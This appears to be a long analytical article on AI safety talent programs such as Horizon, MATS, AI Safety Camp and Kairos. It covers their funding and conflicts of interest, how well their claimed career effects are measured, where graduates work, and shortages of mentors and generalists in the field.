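The three sources after Good Ventures supplied 58 percent of the total. They manage accounts for donors and pass the money on, so the filings don't show whose money it was. Some of it may have come from Open Philanthropy's own donors, which would put those donors' share well above 39 percent. Horizon could settle this by naming everyone who has given more than, say, $100,000.

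### Export controls and the attacks of 2026

In 2023 critics feared that the fellows would distract from rules on technology companies. Two years later the Washington Examiner was more concerned that they were helping to create such rules. Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another as having researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces them. Both got offers to continue in government.

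Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers put American customers ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks could easily have had his own reasons for introducing it, since people worried about the Chinese military tend to support export controls too.

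Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is inaccurate if Horizon keeps to its policy on corporate money. The conflict-of-interest charge doesn't depend on corporate funding, because a foundation can have a stake in a law without profiting from it.

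The route has survived the criticism. The newspaper still named the 1970 law as the route's legal basis, and Horizon kept recruiting. But the politics have become harder. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon, which had hosted a fellow from the first cohort, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and one of his under secretaries also attacked the movement. They were mostly arguing against AI regulation, but an agency head who reads such posts may hesitate to host someone whose salary comes partly from Good Ventures.

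Congress may be more welcoming. The majority party hires most committee staff, and Irwin, writing in October 2026, expected Democrats to take control of the House. A change of majority would bring in many new committee staff in January, just as Horizon's next cohort begins its training.

### Checking a placement for conflicts

A fellow has a conflict of interest when the people paying them have a stake in the work, even if nobody behaves badly. A reader who comes across a placement can ask four things about it:

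| Question | Less worrying | More worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the fellow? | The office, from a wide range of candidates | A funder that favored people who agreed with it |
| Who paid? | Taxpayers, or several donors with different aims | One donor with a view on the bill |
| What did the fellow work on? | Something the donor has no stake in | A rule the donor wants or opposes |
| What did the office disclose? | The fellow's name, the payer and the bills involved | Nothing until a reporter asked |

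The office can turn anyone down, but in practice it picks from people the program has already selected and trained.

One fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' free COVID test and mask program, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Open Philanthropy had no obvious stake in that program, so its funding of the fellow matters little. Its funding matters more for the fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who worked on export controls, a policy many people around Open Philanthropy want. But Horizon published what she did, so anyone who disagrees with the policy can give her advice less weight.

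The fellow in Banks's office is the most troubling case of the three, though perhaps only because so little is known about it. The fellow may have written much of the GAIN AI Act or had no part in it. The office could have cleared this up in a sentence, and an office that accepts a free worker should be willing to say what that worker did.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, is avoiding the problem by hiring an AI fellow directly onto his personal staff for the next Congress. He will probably choose someone who shares his views on AI, as is normal for congressional staff. Voters who dislike the result can vote against him, which they can't do with a foundation.

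## Measuring whether a program changed anyone's career

Horizon's 100 percent is a placement rate, the share of participants who later work or study in the field. It doesn't show whether the participants would have done so without the program, or whether their employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

Suppose a program takes 50 people and 40 of them work on AI safety a year later, a placement rate of 80 percent. If 30 of the 40 would have found such work anyway, the program moved 10 people into the field. If six of those 10 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, the field gained four workers. At $49,000 per participant, as in the early MATS cohorts, the program cost about $61,000 per placement but more than $600,000 per added worker.

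The example somewhat understates the program's value. The 30 people may have started sooner because of the program, and if each gained three months, that adds 7.5 years of work, provided their jobs would otherwise have been empty. Employers also save time when a program has already tested the candidates, even if it changes nobody's career.

Programs usually ask alumni what would have happened without the program. They rarely ask employers whom they would have hired instead, although a manager could answer that in a minute on the day of the hire. 80,000 Hours has come closest, reporting 15 headhunting cases in which the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

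### What MATS alumni said

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them, or 46 percent, replied. Of those, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent in alignment work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the roughly 85 who didn't reply did alignment work, to 90 percent, if all of them did.

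Seventy-eight percent of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure is hard to interpret, because someone who thinks there was a one-in-five chance of never writing the paper could honestly answer "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Ten percent said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

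Thirty percent of surveyed fellows said they would have come without a stipend, at a time when MATS paid $4,800 a month. One evaluation specialist took this as a sign that many fellows were motivated enough to get into the field on their own. They might also have been willing to come unpaid because they valued the program highly. In the same survey, 72 percent called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of the other fellows. The 30 percent figure is better evidence of the stipend's effect than of the program's. MATS had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni, according to its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

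MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents were working on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4 percent. The original figure included five people. Two of them hadn't finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two had replied too late for the statistics, which left one person out of 72. Counting the two late replies would give 4.1 percent, but MATS considered that misleading because it would leave out other people who had replied late. The correction is reasonable, but neither figure is reliable, because alumni who went to work on capabilities have an obvious reason not to answer a safety program's survey.

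A second survey followed in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 alumni answered. MATS gives results by cohort for 106 of them, in nine groups of four to 20 people. In the smallest group, one person's answer changes a percentage by 25 points. The newest cohort does poorly on publications, presumably because its fellows had only just finished the program when the survey went out.

The employment totals are a worse problem because they are implausible. Across all cohorts, the analysis lists 101 of the 106 alumni who replied as working at an AI safety organization and 86 as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI). At least 81 people must therefore be in both categories. Someone on Anthropic's safety team could fit both, but three-quarters of the respondents are unlikely to. The analysis doesn't define either category, so readers can't tell what went wrong.

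In the MATS alumni survey, better research or technical skill tops the table with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger résumé and 24 for professional connections. The commentary contradicts this, saying that alumni named direct skill development less often than connections and credentials. Because alumni chose whether to take part, MATS advises treating the survey as an upper bound on the program's effect.

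### An audit of 17 programs

The specialist who commented on the stipends had experience in evaluation but was new to AI safety. In 2026 they audited what 17 talent programs had published about their own results, using AI to find the documents and then checking each figure against the programs' websites. The sample included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, Horizon, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. It counted Kairos three times, once for the whole organization and once each for its SPAR and Pathfinder programs, so it is slightly less varied than a sample of 17 separate organizations would be.

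| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A cost per outcome that includes overheads | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats about the method beside the main figure | 2 |

The first row is the most damaging because, according to the auditor, all of these programs score their applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each program already has what it needs to form a comparison group.

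The highest placement rates tended to appear in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs gave its 90 percent rate only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gave its 70 percent rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. The programs that published detailed reports, such as MATS and ARENA, reported lower rates.

BlueDot Impact doesn't define the "impactful roles" in its 25 percent claim or say how it counted them. BlueDot reports more than 10,000 alumni on its home page, a quarter of whom would be more than 2,500 people, but it also says that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot counts many jobs outside that group as impactful, or the 25 percent figure covers only some of its graduates.

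The auditor thought rigor fell as funding rose. AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to pay for an outside evaluation and publish it in full. BlueDot, by comparison, had raised $35 million. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had commissioned its evaluation because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer programs had little reason to do the same. His explanation is plausible, but it also means the main funder of the richer programs wasn't requiring them to publish such evidence, even though the listed grants to MATS, BlueDot and Kairos alone total about $120 million.

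### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

As a remedy, the auditor proposed a regression discontinuity, which estimates a program's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, someone who scores 71 gets in and someone who scores 69 doesn't, though the first is probably hardly better than the second. Any sudden difference between such applicants afterward therefore probably comes from the program.

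A hypothetical program scored 360 people and admitted everyone with at least 70 points. Eighteen months later, its staff looked up who was working full-time on AI safety.

| Score | Admitted | Applicants | Working on AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | No | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 55–59 | No | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 60–64 | No | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 65–69 | No | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 40 | 20 | 50% |
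| 75–79 | Yes | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 80–84 | Yes | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Compare everyone admitted with everyone rejected. The shares are 54 and 26 percent, a difference of 28 percentage points, but much of it exists because the program chose stronger people.
2. Compare only the neighbors, those who scored 65–69 and 70–74. The difference falls to 15 points.
3. Subtract the trend. On both sides of the cutoff, the share rises by 5 points from one row to the next, so 5 of the 15 points would probably be there without any program. The remaining jump of 10 points is the estimated effect.

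The program had a placement rate of 54 percent, but it raised the chances of placement for people near the cutoff by 10 percentage points.

With only 40 applicants on each side, however, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which makes the estimate nearly useless. An evaluator would need about 170 people on each side to detect a difference of that size reliably, and more to estimate the trend as well. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so the auditor suggested combining data from several programs.

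Combining results from different programs is a problem because a score of 70 at one may mean something very different from a 70 at another, and the combined result would be an average over quite different cutoffs. A commenter who had hired technical staff in industry described a hiring round that failed because the panel members had different ideas of a strong candidate, which the final scores had hidden. Volunteer mentors with different research interests are likely to disagree even more.

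Random error in the scores can help the comparison, because if luck partly decides who gets 69 and who gets 71, the two groups are more alike. Some evidence suggests that luck matters this much. A senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers for promise and later rated them again. The first ratings of the two strongest performers were "somewhat above average" and "below average". Yale EA, a student group, found that application scores for its fellowship didn't predict how fellows turned out. Tests like this often fail because only high scorers get in, but in two of its five rounds the group had admitted most of the people it interviewed. The comparison isn't valid if reviewers know the cutoff and raise their favorites' scores above it, or if something other than the score decides who gets in.

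### Trying it at MATS

At MATS, the central score determines which applicants the mentors see, but not who gets an offer. Applicants who barely pass that stage almost never get onto a mentor's list, so a comparison at that cutoff would compare one group of rejected applicants with another. A better comparison would be at the bottom of each mentor's list, between people who got offers and people who just missed them. In summer 2026, MATS put about 63 people on a waitlist. Three waitlists of that size would give about 190 near-misses, which might be enough for a simple comparison without data from any other program.

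MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses an existing 584-entry tracker, which records the papers and citations of fellows from cohorts 5 to 9 and links them to the fellows' applications. Staff would have to search just as thoroughly for the jobs and papers of applicants who narrowly missed a place. They would also need permission, since applicants gave MATS their information to apply for a place, not for a study of their careers. The auditor recommended asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal justification, and adding a checkbox to future application forms.

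Many rejected applicants try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Some narrowly rejected applicants will therefore become fellows later, or go to a similar program elsewhere. Dropping them from the comparison would make MATS look better than it is, because they are probably among the most determined people in it. If they stay in, the study measures the effect of getting a place at MATS that time, compared with the alternatives open to rejected applicants. That effect is smaller than the value of research fellowships in general, but it is closer to what a funder of MATS is paying for.

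The result would apply only to people near the cutoff. It would help in deciding whether to pay for 130 places instead of 120, but less in deciding whether MATS should exist, because much of the program's value may come from a few exceptional fellows who were never close to rejection. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the most difference to those near the cutoff. It may well change more careers in that group, but each of those careers could be worth less. If an exceptional fellow does 10 times as much good as one near the cutoff, a 3 percent chance of changing the exceptional fellow's career is worth three times as much as a 10 percent chance of changing the other fellow's.

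### Rejected applicants or a lottery?

A program that can't run a regression discontinuity could find out what its best rejected applicants are doing. One commenter with a background in global health suggested paying them $50 each to fill in a survey. The comparison would still favor the program somewhat, as the 5 points in the invented example show, but it would be much better than no comparison.

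The same commenter also suggested a more ambitious test, a lottery for one round of MATS. The program would pick more good applicants than it had places for, draw names to decide who got in, and follow both those admitted and those turned away for several years. The only systematic difference between the two groups would then be the offer of a place.

| Method | Who is compared | What the program has to change | Main weakness |
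|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey | Nobody | Nothing | Alumni have to guess what would have happened |
| Follow-up of near-misses | Fellows and the best rejected applicants | Nothing, if records exist | The fellows were somewhat better to begin with |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and below the cutoff | Nothing, if scores decided admission | Needs hundreds of people near the cutoff |
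| Lottery | Winners and losers of the draw | How it admits people | Some of the best applicants lose |

The commenter who proposed the lottery admitted it could be "ethically a bit savage", because the strongest applicant could lose a place at a critical point in their career. Someone else replied that the ranking of the best applicants is mostly noise, so a draw with rules announced in advance might be fairer. Applicants who lost the draw could get a certificate saying they had been good enough.

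### Ryan Kidd's objections

Kidd had several reasons for not wanting such a lottery. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters. Mentors volunteer their time and want to work with the best people they can find, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. He also considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, and calls mentors the program's main client. A lottery that annoyed them could do MATS more harm than the information was worth. MATS's most important results, such as new organizations, also usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

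The auditor replied that these are all reasons to study past cohorts. Studying them doesn't require drawing names, give any mentor an unwanted fellow, or make any cohort worse. Most of the delay has also passed, since the fellows of 2022 to 2024 have had plenty of time to found organizations. This seems to answer Kidd completely for near-misses.

His argument about the lottery is stronger, but mentors might still accept a milder version. Each mentor could fill most places as usual, then name two people they would be equally happy to have for the last place and let MATS flip a coin. If that produced 30 pairs per cohort, reaching 170 pairs would take five or six cohorts.

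Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to get the strongest people into safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to recruit people who would never have entered the field. Speed is fairly easy to measure, because the date of someone's first safety job is usually public. If near-misses took 14 months on average to find one and fellows took eight, MATS would be saving about six months per person. The comparison could show a large effect even if everyone in both groups would have entered the field anyway.

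He also doubted that counting jobs reveals much about impact when experts disagree about which safety research is useful. Some think that RLHF, the standard technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, has made AI safer, and others think it has made things worse. A comparison group can't settle that disagreement, but it could show whether MATS puts more people into safety research, which the funder needs to know whatever it thinks of RLHF.

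One reader rejected trying to measure whether programs change careers, and said that programs should assume they work, pick a short-term measure and keep improving it. This is risky because the easiest way to improve a placement rate is to admit people who already have job offers.

The commenter who proposed the lottery also warned that a study of past cohorts is easy to rig. A program could run the analysis privately and share its data only if it liked the results. To prevent this, the auditor would have programs publish their definitions and methods before anyone sees the results, and have someone classify people's jobs without knowing who had been a fellow. Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis but did not say whether it would include rejected applicants.

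### AI Safety Camp's outside evaluation

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a research project with a mentor for several weeks. Its organizers hired the firm Arb Research to assess it. In the resulting report, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the researchers who would not have joined the field without the camp.

The evaluators looked up 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one had published work on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project, but none before it. The evaluators then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction. From this they estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that 5 to 10 percent of participants become safety researchers because of the camp.

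A separate survey got only 24 replies, about a tenth of all participants. Four said that the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight that it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp had been pivotal for nobody who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. The cost of a new researcher depends mostly on which rate one believes. The table assumes 100 participants a year and the two ends of the organizers' proposed budget:

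| Share who become researchers because of the camp | At $60,000 a year | At $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

In its summary, Arb Research gave $12,000 to $30,000, the middle of its own range, which covers only the first two rows.

None of these rates comes from a comparison with people who didn't attend. The evaluators acknowledged that someone at the start of a research career who applies to a safety camp may well publish on safety within a few years anyway. But their filter may have removed some real successes. The eight would not include an experienced AI researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, or an engineer or policy adviser who never published anything.

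The evaluators weren't complete outsiders either. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that both of Arb's directors had been to the camp, and that the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication. Holton, who had no such connection, did the investigation. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, appears in the assessment as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. Still, the assessment includes enough detail for a reader to recalculate its main result, which is rare among these programs.

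### Research years per million dollars

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, went further and tried to put different kinds of program on one scale. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool. The Center calculates a participant's total like this:

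*QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum, over a career, of (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)*

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work relative to an hour of a scientist's. The Center rates a professor at 10 and an engineer or doctoral student at 0.1, so a program that trains engineers, such as ARENA, would have to train 100 engineers to match one professor.

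The Center gives a simple example of a program with 10 undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist, would work from year 2 to year 60, and scores 1 on every other factor. That gives 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the program, the students would do research with no relevance to safety, which counts as zero. The program therefore adds 10 × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

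These are some of the results for more realistic programs, after all the adjustments:

| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
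| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The model makes Atlas look expensive, which fits the earlier complaints about its scholarships. But it also makes one party at a conference look about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, so a funder should probably question the model's assumptions before using it to decide what to fund.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that research loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay. In the simple example, this discount alone would reduce the 58 years of work to the equivalent of about 2.9 years today, and would lower the result from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 2.9. In its introduction to the models, the Center for AI Safety defends the discount by arguing that early research shapes a young field, and adds that a belief in short timelines would justify an even higher rate. Someone who thinks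 the best safety work has to wait for more advanced AI would want a lower rate. A high rate favors programs for older students, because their participants start work sooner.

The Center said its inputs were rough. Most began as guesses after "a short moment of thought", and the Center had not discussed the Atlas figures with that program's main organizers. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* checked the published code, found every ability setting equal to 1, and asked where the model included the assumption that directly funded researchers have 10 times the average ability. The models also assign no value to work in politics or government, so a program like Horizon would score close to zero.

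The models can't show whether programs change careers, because they need that effect as an input. If half of the 10 students in the simple example would have gone into safety research anyway, the program adds 29 QARYs per million dollars instead of 58. A funder can't determine from the model which figure is right, but a study of rejected applicants could provide the missing evidence.

### The funder's own studies

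Coefficient Giving may have more evidence than it has published. Kidd said it had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail and never shared the results, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Its capacity-building team's public evidence is mainly the 2020 and 2023 surveys and the nine personal accounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. So outsiders can't tell whether the $23.6 million grant to MATS in 2025 was based on a comparison with rejected applicants or on what fellows said about themselves.

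Kidd thought these internal studies might be better than an independent evaluation, because Coefficient Giving employs so many of the people who understand both grantmaking and safety research. A critic objected that a grantmaker's job is to pick the best of the available grants, which is different from measuring what a program caused. Another reader would have been satisfied if the funder had published just the rough calculations behind every grant above $10 million. Staff may have good reasons to keep their opinions of particular people private, but they could still publish the method, the number of people followed and the range of the estimate.

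Kidd said he would like to see an independent evaluator, a "GiveWell for AI safety", and would fund one himself if that weren't an obvious conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how career programs track their results. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database that lets programs share information about participants and job applicants who consent. If rejected applicants consent, an evaluator could use the database to follow them from one program to the next.

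## Where graduates went and which jobs stayed unfilled

Several people have counted where the fellows ended up, but nobody has compared their careers with those of rejected applicants. In 2026 MATS announced that 80 percent of its pre-2025 graduates were working directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent had co-founded an AI safety startup that was still active. The startups it names include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs.

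The 10 percent figure counts people, so a company started by three alumni counts three times. Founders give the program different amounts of credit. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, a founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organization probably wouldn't exist without the program. A founder of Timaeus thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

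*Where do AI safety fellows go* covers more programs, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships. About a third of them were in MATS. The author guesses that the 647 are a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship, so the results for all alumni are probably somewhat worse than for this sample.

| Count | Who it covers and how | Result |
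|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni who answered a survey | 78% in alignment work, 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS, 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security |
| *Where do AI safety fellows go* | 647 LinkedIn profiles, which the author sorted by eye | About 4.5% at leading AI companies, outside their safety teams |
| Kairos, 2026 | Past participants, whom an AI agent looked up and staff checked | About 80 people in full-time jobs at core safety organizations |

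None of these counts shows how many alumni work for AI companies, nonprofits, governments and universities. MATS asked about employers in its 2025 survey, but the categories overlap too much to be useful. There are many individual examples. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features Joseph Bloom, who leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Respondents to the 2024 survey included a PhD student at Imperial College London who was basing a thesis on an idea from MATS, and a postdoc who worked on another subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

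People also move between these employers. One woman in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* went from the fellowship to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where she led work on an international report on AI safety, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. A count of graduates by employer would list her as a nonprofit researcher or a company employee, depending on the year.

### Do graduates end up making AI more powerful?

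In 2023 MATS acknowledged a concern that programs like its own might encourage people who go on to advance capabilities. The 1.4 percent figure in its later survey suggests this is rare, but MATS's records of alumni careers show 8 people in safety roles for every 1 in a capabilities role, according to a comment by someone from MATS on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. If that ratio applies to the same alumni as the 80 percent figure, about 10 percent of them work on capabilities, which is about the same share as have co-founded a startup.

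The survey may have missed people who preferred not to answer, and some alumni may have changed jobs since. The "capabilities" label is also loose. Of the three alumni in the 2024 report who chose it to describe their work, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two also did alignment work. The third worked at an incubator on startups meant to make AI safer.

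Another commenter argued that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program sends 500 more people to each side. Capabilities research grows by 5 percent and safety research by 50 percent, so the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from 10 to 7.

The commenter from MATS went further and guessed that a program would do no net harm even if it sent 100 people into capabilities work for each one it sent into safety. They also found a limit of 10 to 1 reasonable, and MATS would be well within either limit.

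But a better ratio isn't enough to answer the question, because it leaves out how soon powerful AI arrives and how good the recruits are. In an example where all the numbers are invented, building powerful AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, so 10,000 researchers need 10 years. Each researcher counts as one average researcher unless the table gives a different value.

| What the program does | Ratio | Years until powerful AI | Safety researcher-years by then |
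|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 10 to 1 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| Sends 500 average people to each side | 7 to 1 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| The same, but safety recruits also speed up capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher would | 7.3 to 1 | 9.1 | 13,600 |
| The same as the second row, but each capabilities recruit does the work of ten | 10 to 1 | 6.7 | 10,000 |
| The same as the second row, but each safety recruit is a tenth as useful | 10 to 1 | 9.5 | 10,000 |

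In the second row, the field gets 43 percent more safety work but loses about six months. That is a good trade if the world mainly lacks researchers, but it may be a bad one if the main need is time for governments to pass laws and sign treaties, because 500 more researchers can't speed up that process. In the last two rows, the field loses time and the program adds no safety work.

The example also assumes that none of the 500 capabilities recruits would have worked on AI without the program. Some surely would have, since AI companies recruit heavily and pay well, and recruiting those people does not speed up AI development.

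### Do safety teams help their companies advance?

An alumnus on a company's safety team counts as a success in all of these figures. Some critics disagree, because a well-behaved model is easier to sell. One commenter worried that researchers were learning to control present systems but not much more intelligent ones, and that companies would keep deploying stronger models until the methods failed.

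MATS's interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 give this some support. At the leading companies, the people who build safety measures into products have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, so their work is both safety work and product development. But the companies fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, so fellowship alumni are more likely to go into research.

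Oliver Habryka thinks the research hasn't helped much either. In the comments on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argued that the Chinese model Kimi K2 was about as aligned as Anthropic's models, despite all the safety researchers who had joined Anthropic. He also thought working at AI companies had pressured many people to understate the danger. Kidd replied that AI companies were growing two- or threefold a year and that, although he didn't welcome this, it would be worse if safety work failed to keep up.

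Kimi K2 is weaker evidence than Habryka suggests, because its developers could have used methods that safety researchers at other companies had published. His point about pressure is harder to dismiss, since an employee who thinks their company's product is too dangerous to build has a salary, and often shares, that depend on building it.

### Did the movement help create the companies?

One commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in catastrophic risks. The commenter thought that capacity building has probably done much more harm than good so far if those companies count as its results.

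Most of the programs in Open Philanthropy's pipeline can't have caused this, because DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, the year Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety. The criticism applies better to the older movement and to the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

Habryka found the commenter's conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for three companies should also credit it with a long public record of worrying about AI and with ideas that people now use to make sense of the problem. Bergal agreed, and doubted that the movement had sped up powerful AI enough to matter. She thought that without it the world would be facing the same risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". She expects any future speedup to be far smaller because so much money now goes into AI for other reasons.

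Neither of them can show what would have happened without the movement. Bergal's argument about the future is stronger than the rest of her reply, because a few dozen alumni make little difference to companies that can hire almost anyone.

Habryka proposed judging a program by whether it mostly sends people to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. He was willing to bet on how the two kinds of program would turn out. Bergal didn't address this test, but she expected most programs to add far more to work on catastrophic risks than to AI capabilities.

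The test applies to employers rather than job titles, so an alignment researcher at OpenAI might fail it and a journalist trained by Tarbell would probably pass. Horizon is harder to classify because its fellows explain technology to lawmakers but also gain influence. To apply the test to MATS, a funder would need to know how many of the 80 percent work for companies that build powerful AI. MATS could publish that number without naming anyone.

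### Thousands of applicants and too few supervisors

SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500. MATS accepts about 1 applicant in 18. Kidd reported in late 2025 that fellowship applications were growing 80% a year, while the number of working researchers was growing 25%. At those rates, applications would rise nearly sixfold in three years and the number of working researchers would nearly double.

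Kidd wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growth of 25 percent a year would make it six times larger in that time, and a tenfold increase would require 33 percent a year.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said the field would always have jobs for the best people. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and FAR.AI was doubling. Yet hiring managers told him they had money and vacancies but couldn't find good enough candidates. Every new employee needs a manager, and one manager on the Anthropic team had 18 direct reports. Employers therefore look for people who can soon lead others, a skill that a ten-week fellowship rarely teaches.

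MATS's interviewees described the same problem. Senior researchers can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations avoid hiring anyone who needs training. These organizations rely most on recommendations from colleagues they trust because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. Some interviewees thought three-month fellowships were too short to show who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but could test four or five times as many people.

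MATS nevertheless turns away most of the researchers who apply to be mentors. Mentor applications had been growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows. So the field has plenty of people willing to supervise, but too few whom MATS's advisers rate highly. Kairos is trying to make better use of the others by hiring research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors. If that works, some of the field's supervisors have been underused for lack of support.

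### Generalists, founders and grantmakers

In April 2026 Kairos argued that generalists, such as program managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and people who start organizations, had replaced researchers as the field's biggest shortage. Its staff counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected that year, and about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with 300 places. They had heard that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer are qualified.

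Kairos based its claim on conversations with about 30 senior people, but it was also advertising a new program for generalists, so the claim needs checking. MATS's interviews, held a few months earlier, seem to contradict it, because the technical organizations most wanted "iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of work. Both findings can be right, since a field may have many research jobs that are fairly easy to fill and a few management jobs that stay empty for months.

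In a smaller set of eight interviews, staff at AI safety organizations gave mixed accounts of hiring for operations. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half of the roles they handled in a year involved operations. But a manager at a small research organization said it had no shortage, because a personal recommendation had filled its last vacancy. A member of a training course said several generalists in the group were looking for operations jobs but couldn't get one without knowing someone.

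Part of the shortage depends on what employers mean by "qualified". Kairos wanted people who were strongly committed to the mission and already knew a good deal about AI safety. One person in the smaller set of interviews thought an experienced manager could learn the necessary background in weeks, but another thought a project manager without it would struggle to manage researchers. If the first is right, employers could fill many of these jobs by teaching the background after hiring.

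Kidd blames the shortage of founders on status. He says the field gives researchers more prestige, better pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders get, and that its best-known podcast mostly interviews researchers. He also thinks the caution that makes people worry about AI makes them less likely to start a company, and that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed young organizations' growth. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he heads one of those organizations.

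Habryka also wants more people to start organizations, but he pointed out that the most obvious examples of founders in AI safety are the people behind Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. He expects that young people who get general encouragement to start a safety company will end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such startups, compared with about 150 organizations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more startups would follow.

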